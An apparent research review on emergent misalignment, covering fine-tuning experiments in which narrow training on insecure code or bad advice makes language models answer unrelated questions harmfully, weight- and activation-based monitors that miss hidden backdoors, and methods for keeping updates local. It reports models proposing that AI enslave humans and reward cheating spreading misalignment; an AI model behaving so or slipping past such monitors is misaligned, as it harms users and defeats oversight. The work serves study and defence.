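Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one subject can make it give harmful answers on many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is the clearest known case of a narrow update with wide effects. It shows that a developer can't infer from the subject of the training data how widely an update will affect the model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary, well-made training data, because models mostly remain well behaved after comparable updates with good answers.

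### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, first released in February 2025. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

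They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and coherence. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a lower rate, 6%, on a broader set of 48 questions. Betley and colleagues saw a rate of about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

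The experiments included three kinds of control model: one trained on secure code, one trained to comply with harmful requests, and one trained on the same insecure code but with requests that openly asked for it, for example for teaching. None became broadly misaligned in the way the original insecure-code model did. The last control is the most important for locality because its training answers and subject were the same as the misaligned model's. A developer who chose safety tests by subject would have chosen the same tests for both insecure-code datasets.

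The misaligned model also usually kept refusing openly harmful requests, unlike models that lose their refusals after harmless fine-tuning. Refusal tests could therefore have missed the problem.

### What other experiments have found

Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. They have found it in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and even a rank-one LoRA adapter can cause it. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model that had received no safety training, so damage to safety training can't be the whole explanation.

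Training data need not look harmful to cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model they had told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when questions had the same format as the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model could still cause misalignment with such numbers removed.

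### Why this strains the locality argument

The insecure-code update changes the model's answers to questions that share neither a subject nor any obvious skill with the training data, whereas an update with local effects would change only its answers to coding requests.

A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's tendency to give harmful answers in subject k is

scoreₖ = dₖ + c

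where dₖ is a weight used only for that subject and c is a weight shared by all subjects. All the weights start at zero. If gradient descent raises the coding score to 1, it moves the coding weight and the shared weight by 0.5 each. The medical score then also rises by 0.5, although no training example mentioned medicine. If the training data cover four subjects and raise each of their scores to 1, the four private weights move by only 0.2 each, while c moves by 0.8. Harmful answers in a fifth subject then become even more likely.

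In a real model, c might represent the kind of author who is writing. A programmer who silently inserts security flaws is probably careless or malicious, and such a person would also give bad medical advice. Writing the same code for a security class doesn't imply either trait, which would explain why the educational control didn't become misaligned.

### Which answers change most

If misalignment spreads through something that prompts share, the developer needs to know which prompts share it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's subject from its task by building twelve datasets, which crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each dataset and tested it on all twelve.

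Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that asked for the same kind of work than to prompts on the same subject. Training a model on bad tax advice would therefore be more likely to affect its medical advice than its summaries of tax documents. The tax company's test plan is based on the opposite assumption. Part of the reason may be that a summary leaves less room for a harmful answer than a request for advice does. But the pattern also appeared in an artificial language, where the researchers could vary the two kinds of similarity separately. In that setting, misalignment also spread further from tasks that the model had learned well. If this holds for large models, companies that fine-tune models on tasks the models already do well run a greater risk of spreading misalignment, although the result comes from six tasks and one small model.

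In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the spread of misalignment from the model's internal states before fine-tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the model's internal state was from the average state for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

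Li and colleagues describe the effect as localized in the model's internal space, which partly supports a weaker form of locality. A developer might use these distances to decide which prompts to test first. But the researchers calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate. Distance also did not predict how the answers changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random words. And harmfulness declined gradually with distance, so there was no boundary beyond which a developer could skip testing.

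Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that fine-tuning shifted the internal states for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike where the two sets of states had overlapped before fine-tuning. The states before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions, which is useful for ranking prompts but leaves at least half of the variation unexplained.

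### Is there a shared persona?

Nadaf tested the idea of a shared author by intervening in the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He first had the model read identical answers after descriptions of either a reckless speaker or a careful one. Because the answers were the same, the difference in the model's internal states reflected the described speaker. He kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four subjects, including code. The resulting subspaces overlapped across subjects about 650 times as much as random ones would.

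He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this persona subspace from its internal states. In a separate test, he added the subspace's main direction to the original model without any fine-tuning. A third experiment left the internal states alone and removed the subspace from the weight updates. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, which was 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning with no intervention:

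| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from internal states during training | 0.0% | 27.5% (random subspace removed) |
| Add its main direction to the original model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% (random direction added) |
| Remove the subspace from the weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% (nothing removed) |

This is strong evidence that a subspace present before fine-tuning can carry misalignment from one subject to others. It is weaker evidence that the subspace represents misalignment specifically. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have removed the ability to play any bad character. The random control also removed much less of what the model normally uses. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the finished model may have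 had other ways to express it.

The contrast between the first and third rows matters for work with task vectors. The subspace had a large effect in the internal states, yet blocking the matching directions in the weights had no effect. The comparison is imperfect because different sets of weight matrices were trained in the two experiments. Still, a direction that controls behaviour in the internal states needn't be the direction in which training moves the weights.

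Li and colleagues dispute that all misaligned models share one persona. They extracted a misalignment direction from each model's internal states. The directions from the models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from the models trained on medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

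A draft analysis of six misaligned Llama models also reports nearly orthogonal directions. The average direction for bad medical advice was about 100 degrees from the one for profane or malicious replies. Despite this large angle, adding a profane or malicious direction to models trained on bad advice made them more misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides some evidence of shared parts, identifying three attention heads that appear in the same places in separately misaligned models and whose outputs can partly replace one another.

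These results can be reconciled if several structures are involved and the format of the training data affects which ones change. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. If there are several structures rather than a single persona, testing is harder, because a developer who has checked for one kind of misalignment still has to check for the others.

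### Cosines with an "evil" direction

The evidence on personas comes from internal states, which a developer can observe only by running the model on some input. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, looked for a sign of misalignment in the weights themselves. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracted the two sets of weights:

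w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

The original weights cancel, so w is the difference between two task vectors. Changes that both fine-tunes share, such as adapting to the format of the examples, also tend to cancel. If τ₊ = b + s and τ₋ = −b + s, where b is the behaviour and s is the shared change, then w = τ₊ − τ₋ = 2b. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their safety vector in a similar way.

Adding or subtracting w changed how sycophantic a model was, often on a wider range of inputs than the equivalent change to internal states did. It could also partly reverse the sycophancy and loss of refusals caused by ordinary fine-tuning, while keeping the gains on the new task. The examples used to build w were narrow, so these useful effects also show narrow training changing behaviour widely.

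Fierro and Roger built an "evil" direction and computed its cosine similarity with the task vectors of other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, updates that caused emergent misalignment had higher similarity than control updates. Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary. Monitoring updates this way could let a developer detect a problem without finding a prompt that triggers it.

A monitor checks whether an update's cosine with the evil direction is higher than it is for harmless updates, and even a small cosine can be clearly higher. Suppose harmless updates have cosines of about 0.010 with that direction, with a standard deviation of 0.002. An update with a cosine of 0.020 would be five standard deviations above them, although only 0.04% of its squared length lies along the evil direction. The argument for skipping tests treats a small cosine like this as a sign that two updates have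 little to do with each other.

The comparison has to be with similar harmless updates, because random directions set too low a bar. Nadaf computed the gradient that most increases the probability of misaligned answers over aligned ones, then compared several weight changes with it:

| Weight change | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Finished updates of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
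| First training step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
| First training step on ordinary chat | 0.0233 |

The updates that had made models misaligned had cosines about a thousand times larger than chance, but at most a sixth of the cosine for one step on harmless chat. A developer who ranked the four by cosine would have flagged the harmless chat. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a long training run can end up in a very different direction from its first step, and Nadaf didn't include finished harmless updates. Still, both this gradient and Fierro and Roger's direction are meant to represent misalignment, and only Fierro and Roger's direction has been useful for telling harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones.

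*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) is a larger test of weights-only detection. Its method compares an update with reference updates from harmful and harmless training. It separated models trained to comply with harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. In one comparison, the two kinds of training used the same prompts and differed only in whether the answers complied or refused. For models with a hidden backdoor, the AUC was 0.23, worse than guessing, but adding examples of backdoored updates to the references raised it to 0.72. A high similarity to known harmful updates is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low similarity is only weak evidence against kinds of harm missing from the references.

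Monitors based on internal states also depend on a list of known traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model along seven trait directions taken from the model before fine-tuning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), this monitor distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, but detected significant drift only at about the point where the model's answers became measurably misaligned.

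### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Emergent Mirage* that the effect is brittle. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent its return. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

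This casts doubt on the proposed fix more than on the misalignment, which Rao and colleagues did reproduce. It also gives developers little reason to skip tests, because an update is even harder to assess in advance if its side effects depend on the length of its training answers. Rao and colleagues also found that cosines between successive changes to the LoRA adapter didn't track misalignment. These cosines show when training changes direction, but not whether the new direction is harmful. Fierro and Roger compared updates with a fixed evil direction, so this result isn't a failed replication of theirs.

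A more serious doubt concerns the original control. In Nadaf's own runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. These models did not reproduce the ordering found in GPT-4o and may have reversed it. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, but it was only about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared. The explanation based on the author's apparent intent may therefore depend on the model.

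Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the same subject as the training data. They express each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

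If a model is deceptive in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% after, Δ is 0.4. These are the averages over the thirteen datasets:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception only |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
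| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The effect is real in most of these models, but its size varies widely. The two newest models changed least, possibly because newer models are more resistant. However, Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have less influence on Qwen3.8-27B because most of its layers have an unusual design and the adapters only partly reach them. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes rather than misalignment. Each model had only one training run per dataset.

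The measured misalignment also depended on the choice of questions. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but increased discrimination by 0.18 on the new scale. Gemma-4-31B looked nearly unaffected on average but became much more deceptive. A developer who checked only an overall score could easily mistake such an update for a local one.

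### Do ordinary updates have wide effects too?

For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models' misalignment scores hardly changed. Nadaf found a similar contrast with data from four subjects. After training on bad answers, 26.9% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after training on the same amount of harmless data. These controls are probably the best evidence that ordinary updates leave dispositions such as honesty roughly unchanged.

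Emergent misalignment doesn't show that narrow updates are local. Nadaf also measured how much training raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The bad data raised it by 128 units and the harmless data by 115. The harmless data also made well-behaved answers more likely, which helps explain why the model's behaviour stayed good. But an update confined to the subjects in its training data would not have changed the probability of either kind of answer.

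Repairing misaligned models also shows that narrow, harmless training can change behaviour far outside its own subject. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers from one subject and one kind of work, and in most cases this brought misalignment on a broad set of questions close to zero. In the linear model, good answers about finance would lower the shared weight c just as bad ones raise it. The repair may work so widely only because the model starts out misaligned, and response length could account for some of its apparent speed, as in Rao and colleagues' experiment.

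The line between harmful and ordinary data is also less clear than the controls suggest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most popular answers caused some too. Li and colleagues worked with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, which also causes emergent misalignment. Reinforcement learning can cause it when a model finds ways to cheat, even if nobody has written a bad example.

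Ordinary datasets contain mistakes, and it is unclear how many it takes to cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. But a model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the training data. A company that fine-tunes a model on carefully checked tax answers probably faces only a small risk of emergent misalignment. If a few hundred of those answers are confidently wrong, the company has reason to test the model's medical advice as well as its tax advice.

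## How could a developer make and check a claim that an update is local?

Developers can train an update so that it barely changes the model's outputs on inputs they choose in advance. The available methods give little assurance about other inputs, so developers still need to test the updated model to support a claim that the update is local. For a single disposition such as refusal, though, a few thousand well-chosen prompts can support a useful claim. OpenAI's published rules allow lighter checks after some updates, but they don't allow evidence from the weights to replace tests.

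### Penalising changes on chosen inputs

The most direct method adds a penalty to training. Porrello and colleagues take the output change that the linear approximation predicts, τ · ∇f(x; θ₀), and average its square over the inputs they want to protect. This gives τᵀGτ, where G is the average of ∇f(x; θ₀)∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ. Their method, TAK, then minimises

loss on the new task + β τᵀGτ

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, which limits what this update does by itself, as locality requires.

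G has too many entries to store, so TAK approximates it with two small matrices per layer. One describes the layer's inputs, and the other describes how strongly the layer's output affects the model's final output. Computing these for all eight image tasks took about four minutes, with 128 examples per task. During training, the penalty raised peak memory use by 12% to 22%. For the middle-sized CLIP model, the stored matrices took up 550 megabytes. Compressing them to 70 megabytes lowered accuracy by about one point. The matrices grow with the square of a layer's width, so they would be much larger for a language model.

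The penalty works well on image tasks. When Porrello and colleagues added eight task vectors at full strength to the smallest CLIP model, average accuracy was 76.7% with linearized fine-tuning alone and 85.8% with TAK. The penalty also made subtraction more selective. With TAK, subtraction reduced accuracy on the target tasks to 3.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.4%. Without the penalty, linearized fine-tuning left target accuracy at 9.3% and ImageNet accuracy at 60.5%.

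Porrello and colleagues call the method "dataless" because whoever trains the update doesn't need the protected data. Someone who has the data must still compute G first. For example, a company's safety team could compute G once from its harmful prompts and give the product team the matrices instead of the prompts.

Protecting some inputs can make an update's effect on others worse. Suppose a model's willingness to answer a request is linear in two weights, and tax training must raise it by 1 on tax questions, which have the input (1, 1). Ordinary gradient descent gives the update (0.5, 0.5). If training also penalizes any change on requests about weapons, which have the input (0, 1), it gives the update (1, 0) instead. This doubles the change on requests with the input (1, 0), from 0.5 to 1.

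| Request | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax question (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Weapons request (0, 1), protected | +0.5 | 0 |
| Fraud request (1, 0), unprotected | +0.5 | +1 |

The model still has to learn the tax task, so training shifts the change to the weight that the penalty doesn't cover. A developer who tested only weapons requests would see a perfect result, even though the effect on fraud requests had doubled.

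The published evidence doesn't establish how often this happens. Porrello and colleagues found that TAK's task vectors had almost no effect on images from other tasks, and they suggest using this to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the penalty had protected those other tasks during training. A fairer test would use images from a ninth task that the penalty didn't cover. The main experiments also use only CLIP and the small language model T5-base, and none of them tests refusal or honesty.

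*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies the same idea to safety, seeking to improve a model on a new task while preserving its behaviour on a set of harmful prompts. One way to do this is a null-space projection, which removes from each layer's update any part that acts on the inputs the layer receives on those prompts. If every layer has this constraint, the first layer's output on a protected prompt stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the last layer. The model's final output on that prompt is therefore exactly the same, even if training would otherwise have shifted it towards refusal.

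Exact protection uses up directions quickly. A layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs has only 4,096 independent input directions. A 50-token prompt can take up 50 of them, so 82 such prompts could rule out any update to the layer. A developer with thousands of harmful prompts would have to protect only the most important directions, which would make the guarantee approximate.

### Restricting which weights can change

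A simpler approach is to freeze most of the model. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) train just the four weight matrices in each attention layer, and find that these layers stay closer to the linear approximation during fine-tuning than the whole model does. The method takes less compute than ordinary fine-tuning, and its task vectors merge better. On eight image tasks with the smallest CLIP model, the merged model averaged 78.4%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary and 76.3% for linearized fine-tuning. On seven language tasks with a small T5 model, the corresponding averages were 85.3%, 73.2% and 77.8%.

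These gains depend on scaling the vectors down. Porrello and colleagues found that eight attention-only vectors at full strength gave the smallest CLIP model an accuracy of 22.5%, even worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Adding TAK's penalty raised this to 60.3%. Freezing weights also doesn't protect any particular input, because the attention layers process every request. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on the merged tasks, so their comparisons can't show what happens to refusals.

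A developer could instead choose which weights to change by their effect on a behaviour. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) first look for a circuit, the small set of components that matter most for refusing one category of harmful request. They then fine-tune only the circuit's weights in two copies of the model, training one to refuse harmful prompts and the other to comply. The edit is the difference between the two copies' weights, multiplied by a chosen strength. It changes less than 5% of the weights and adds no computation when the model runs, but each category needs its own circuit search and two fine-tuning runs.

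Of the methods described here, this one has the most relevant safety tests, which cover six models and five categories of harm. For Llama-3.1-8B, an edit aimed at crime raised the refusal rate on harmful crime prompts from 42.2% to 83.6%, while the rate on harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. Editing the same kind of matrices without selecting a circuit gave a similar refusal rate on the harmful prompts but raised the rate on the harmless ones to 15.4%. Selecting a circuit mattered much less for the three Gemma models, where it changed the refusal rate on harmless crime prompts by less than one percentage point.

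However, the crime edit also raised Llama's score on WildJailbreak, a general set of jailbreak prompts, from 32.0% to 83.8%. Some of those prompts concern crime, so part of the increase was intended. But Kasliwal and colleagues also found that different categories of harm share much of the same circuit, so an edit to that circuit for one category would affect others too. This is welcome when the edit strengthens refusals, but an edit that weakened refusals in one category could presumably spread in the same way.

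The edits also compose well, even though their effects aren't confined to one category. On a smaller Llama model, combining edits for two or three categories changed each edit's selectivity by no more than about two percentage points.

### Constraining the update's direction

Other methods constrain the direction of the update without looking at any inputs. *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (Das and Roy, 2026) introduces AURA, a method for LoRA adapters, whose update to a layer is a product BA. The columns of B determine which directions in the model's internal state the adapter can change. AURA freezes the earlier adapters and adds a penalty of ‖BₙₑwᵀBₒₗd‖² for each of them, which trains the new adapter to change different directions. The extra computation is small, but the developer has to keep every earlier adapter.

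Das and Roy tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a maths task, then a formatting task, then TruthfulQA, without clearing the model's memory of the conversation in between. They report that ordinary adapters lost 23.3% on alignment benchmarks and that AURA recovered 23.0%. This is a large recovery, but it comes from a single study and is weak evidence about the tax update. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which has more to do with honesty than with refusal. The damage also came from earlier text that stayed in memory while the adapters changed. Finally, AURA avoids only the directions of earlier adapters, so if a model learned to refuse during its original training, there is no safety adapter for AURA to avoid.

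A developer could create a local update. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trains safety as a LoRA adapter and reports that the adapter is nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the model's existing weights, with a similarity typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapter changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, but changed the model's internal states on harmless prompts less. A developer could reattach such an adapter after each update, but would have to test the combination each time.

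*Safe LoRA* takes almost the opposite approach to avoiding safety directions. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, keep the part of an update that lies along the change made by safety training. For each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's to get a matrix V. They then replace the update ΔW with CΔW, where

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Safe LoRA replaces a layer's update with its projected version only when the two differ enough in direction. The method needs no training data and takes at most a few seconds per layer. Hsu and colleagues tested safety directly by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 purely harmful examples. With Safe LoRA, the model's answers scored between 1.06 and 1.18 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the version of the projection.

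The projection probably does not explain this. The formula requires VᵀV to be invertible. The attention matrices in Llama-2-7B are square, so V must also be invertible, which makes C the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. The exact version should therefore give no protection. Hsu and colleagues report that it does, so their code probably computes something different, perhaps because of rounding errors.

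Safe LoRA also has a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which isn't a true projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each of V's main directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction. If ‖V‖ is 2 and V's largest singular value is 0.3, no part of the update keeps more than 4.5% of its size. Safe LoRA may therefore work mostly by shrinking the update in a few layers, much as averaging with the old weights did in Farn and colleagues' repairs. Deleting the update from those layers would be a good control.

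A developer using the method also has to test the model's answers for safety, because otherwise they can't know whether the chosen threshold and reference model work. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold that decides which layers to project, trying values between 0.1 and 1.0. For Qwen-2, it found that a ready-made instruction-tuned model wasn't good enough for constructing the safety directions.

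### A worked argument for the tax update

Suppose the company has trained its tax update with one of these methods and wants to reuse its old refusal results. "The update is local" is too vague to test, so it might write the argument like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Of the harmful non-tax requests that the old version refuses, the new version gives a harmful answer to fewer than 0.1% |
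| Inputs covered | Requests like those in the past year's logs, in three prompt formats |
| Inputs not covered | Tax requests, and requests from attackers who search for weaknesses |
| Main evidence | No harmful answers to 3,000 randomly sampled requests |
| Supporting evidence | Two control updates, the size of the update, and the change in the probability of refusing |
| Defeated by | A harmful answer in the sample, a larger drop in refusals than in the matched control, or another change to the model |

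The number 3,000 comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Prompts with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

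An update that causes no failures on 60 prompts could still fail on one request in twenty. A single failure in 3,000 prompts raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%, which is too high to support the claim as written. The company should fix the number of prompts in advance, because adding more until the result looks good would make the stated confidence wrong.

The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose someone writes 60 harmful requests and has a language model rephrase each one 50 times, making 3,000 prompts. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the others. If the results within each group of 50 have a correlation of 0.2, survey statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 3,000 prompts then give about as much information as 280 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 1.1%.

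The limit must also account for grading mistakes. If the classifier that grades the answers catches only 90% of the harmful ones, a limit of 0.1% on detected failures becomes about 0.11% on actual failures. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

#### Formats and controls

Interactions between updates can almost disappear in one prompt format and grow in another, so the company should present each request as raw text, in its product's template, and in a chat template that it didn't use for training. A format that resembles the tax examples would also be useful. If a request counts as a failure when any format produces a harmful answer, the 0.1% limit applies to requests that fail in at least one tested format. Three formats produce 9,000 responses from each version, but the sample still contains only 3,000 independent requests.

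A matched control update helps find the cause of any damage. The company could fine-tune the old version on the same tax questions, with the same settings and number of steps, but use the old version's own answers as the training targets. If refusals weaken just as much, the training procedure is probably the cause, and correcting the tax answers won't fix it. If only the real update weakens them, the new answers are the more likely cause.

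The second control should be an update known to be bad, such as one trained on 100 harmful examples. If the safety tests fail to detect that update, passing them is very weak evidence that the tax update left safety unchanged.

#### Size and small movements

The update's direction is of little use without its size. The company should record the length ‖τ‖ and the predicted change τᵀGτ on its safety prompts, then compare both with those of earlier updates. It could also test the model with the tax update at 1.5 times its normal strength. If refusals drop sharply at that strength, the released version may be close to the same failure, even if it passed every test.

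Comparing the probability of a refusal before and after the update can reveal the same danger earlier. The comparison should use the last version that passed the full tests as the baseline, because small drops can add up over several updates. If the company instead compares each month's version with the previous month's, twelve drops just within the 0.1% limit could add up to nearly 1.2% over a year.

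#### Other behaviour outside tax

Even a strong result for refusals gives little evidence about other dispositions, as the insecure-code experiment showed. The company needs separate claims for honesty and sycophancy, with tests that include medical questions, personal advice and open conversation. It must also test tax requests again.

More claims require more prompts. If the company makes five claims with 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five at once, it can use 99% confidence for each. The limit for a clean result on n prompts is then about 4.6/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 4,600 prompts per claim.

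### Could evidence from the weights justify fewer tests?

Running a few thousand prompts and grading the answers automatically is fairly cheap. A company would most like to skip the expensive tests, in which experts spend days trying to break the model. It might propose to skip them whenever τᵀGτ is low on its safety prompts.

To justify that rule, the company needs a record of past updates, with the weight measure and full test results for each. The same arithmetic then applies to updates instead of prompts. If 60 updates had low values on the weight measure and none proved harmful, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such updates are harmful. At one update a month, collecting that record would take five years, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 250 years of updates.

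The company could train 60 experimental updates much sooner, but the record would apply only to similar updates. Changing the base model or training method could make the record obsolete.

The value of the measure depends mainly on how many harmful updates it catches. Suppose 2% of updates do serious damage to safety, and 70% of harmless updates have low values:

| Harmful updates that the measure catches | Risk that an update with a low value is harmful |
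|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0.03% |

If the measure catches half of the harmful updates, the chance that an update it passes is harmful is only slightly below the original 2%. If it catches 90%, the company could skip the expensive tests for about two thirds of its updates, and each of those would have about a one in 340 chance of being harmful.

Estimating the catch rate is difficult because harmful updates are rare. If 2% of updates are harmful, a record of 60 would contain about one. The company could train 30 harmful updates on purpose, and if the measure caught all of them, the company could be 95% confident that the catch rate for such updates is above 90%. But accidental damage may look different from deliberate damage, and existing weight-based measures have missed hidden backdoors and harmless-looking data that weakened refusals.

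Liu and colleagues offer a Bayesian argument for trusting a measurement of the weights. They argue that if different tasks use separate features (A), the model must have both disentanglement (B) and orthogonal columns in its weight matrices (C). Seeing orthogonal columns should then make disentanglement more likely:

P(B | C) = q + (1 − q) × P(A) / P(C)

Here q is the probability that a model with orthogonal columns but without separate features is disentangled anyway.

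Orthogonal columns are stronger evidence of separate features when fewer models have them. If half of all models have separate features and 55% have orthogonal columns, seeing such columns raises the probability of separate features from 50% to 91%. If 95% of models have orthogonal columns, it rises only to 53%. To estimate these percentages for a safety case, a developer would need data on models in which someone has measured both properties. Near-orthogonality between task vectors is weak evidence that updates are local, because almost every pair of updates shows it.

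Measurements of the weights are more useful for deciding when to add tests than which ones to remove. An unusually large update, or one predicted to greatly change the model's responses to harmful prompts, could trigger expert testing that the company had not planned. If the measure misses a harmful update, the company is no worse off than without it, because it hasn't removed any tests.

### What OpenAI requires after an update

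Engineers in other safety-critical industries use change impact analysis to work out which parts of a safety case a modification could affect. An accepted argument that a fine-tune's effects are local would let AI developers do the same.

OpenAI comes closest to this in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union and released in May. The framework provides for "lighter-touch model evaluations" at certain points, such as the release of an updated model. These can show whether the model needs more safeguards or a new version of its safety report. OpenAI also reconsiders the reports for its most capable models every six months. It doesn't consider a new version necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or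 safer" under the EU's code of practice.

So OpenAI adjusts its assessment to the size of the change. But the exemptions concern the report, and none of them lets the company infer safety from the subject of the training data or the geometry of the weights. An update that weakens refusals could also qualify for the capability exemption. A separate rule partly covers that case by requiring a new assessment when OpenAI has reason to think its grounds for accepting a risk no longer hold. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that could undermine those grounds, much like the last row of the tax argument. The framework deals with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so it mostly doesn't cover everyday honesty and flattery.

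OpenAI has more recently called for more checks, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

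OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it outside its isolated research environment, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. For the first review, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it tends to behave. Public release requires a wider set of alignment and safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models.

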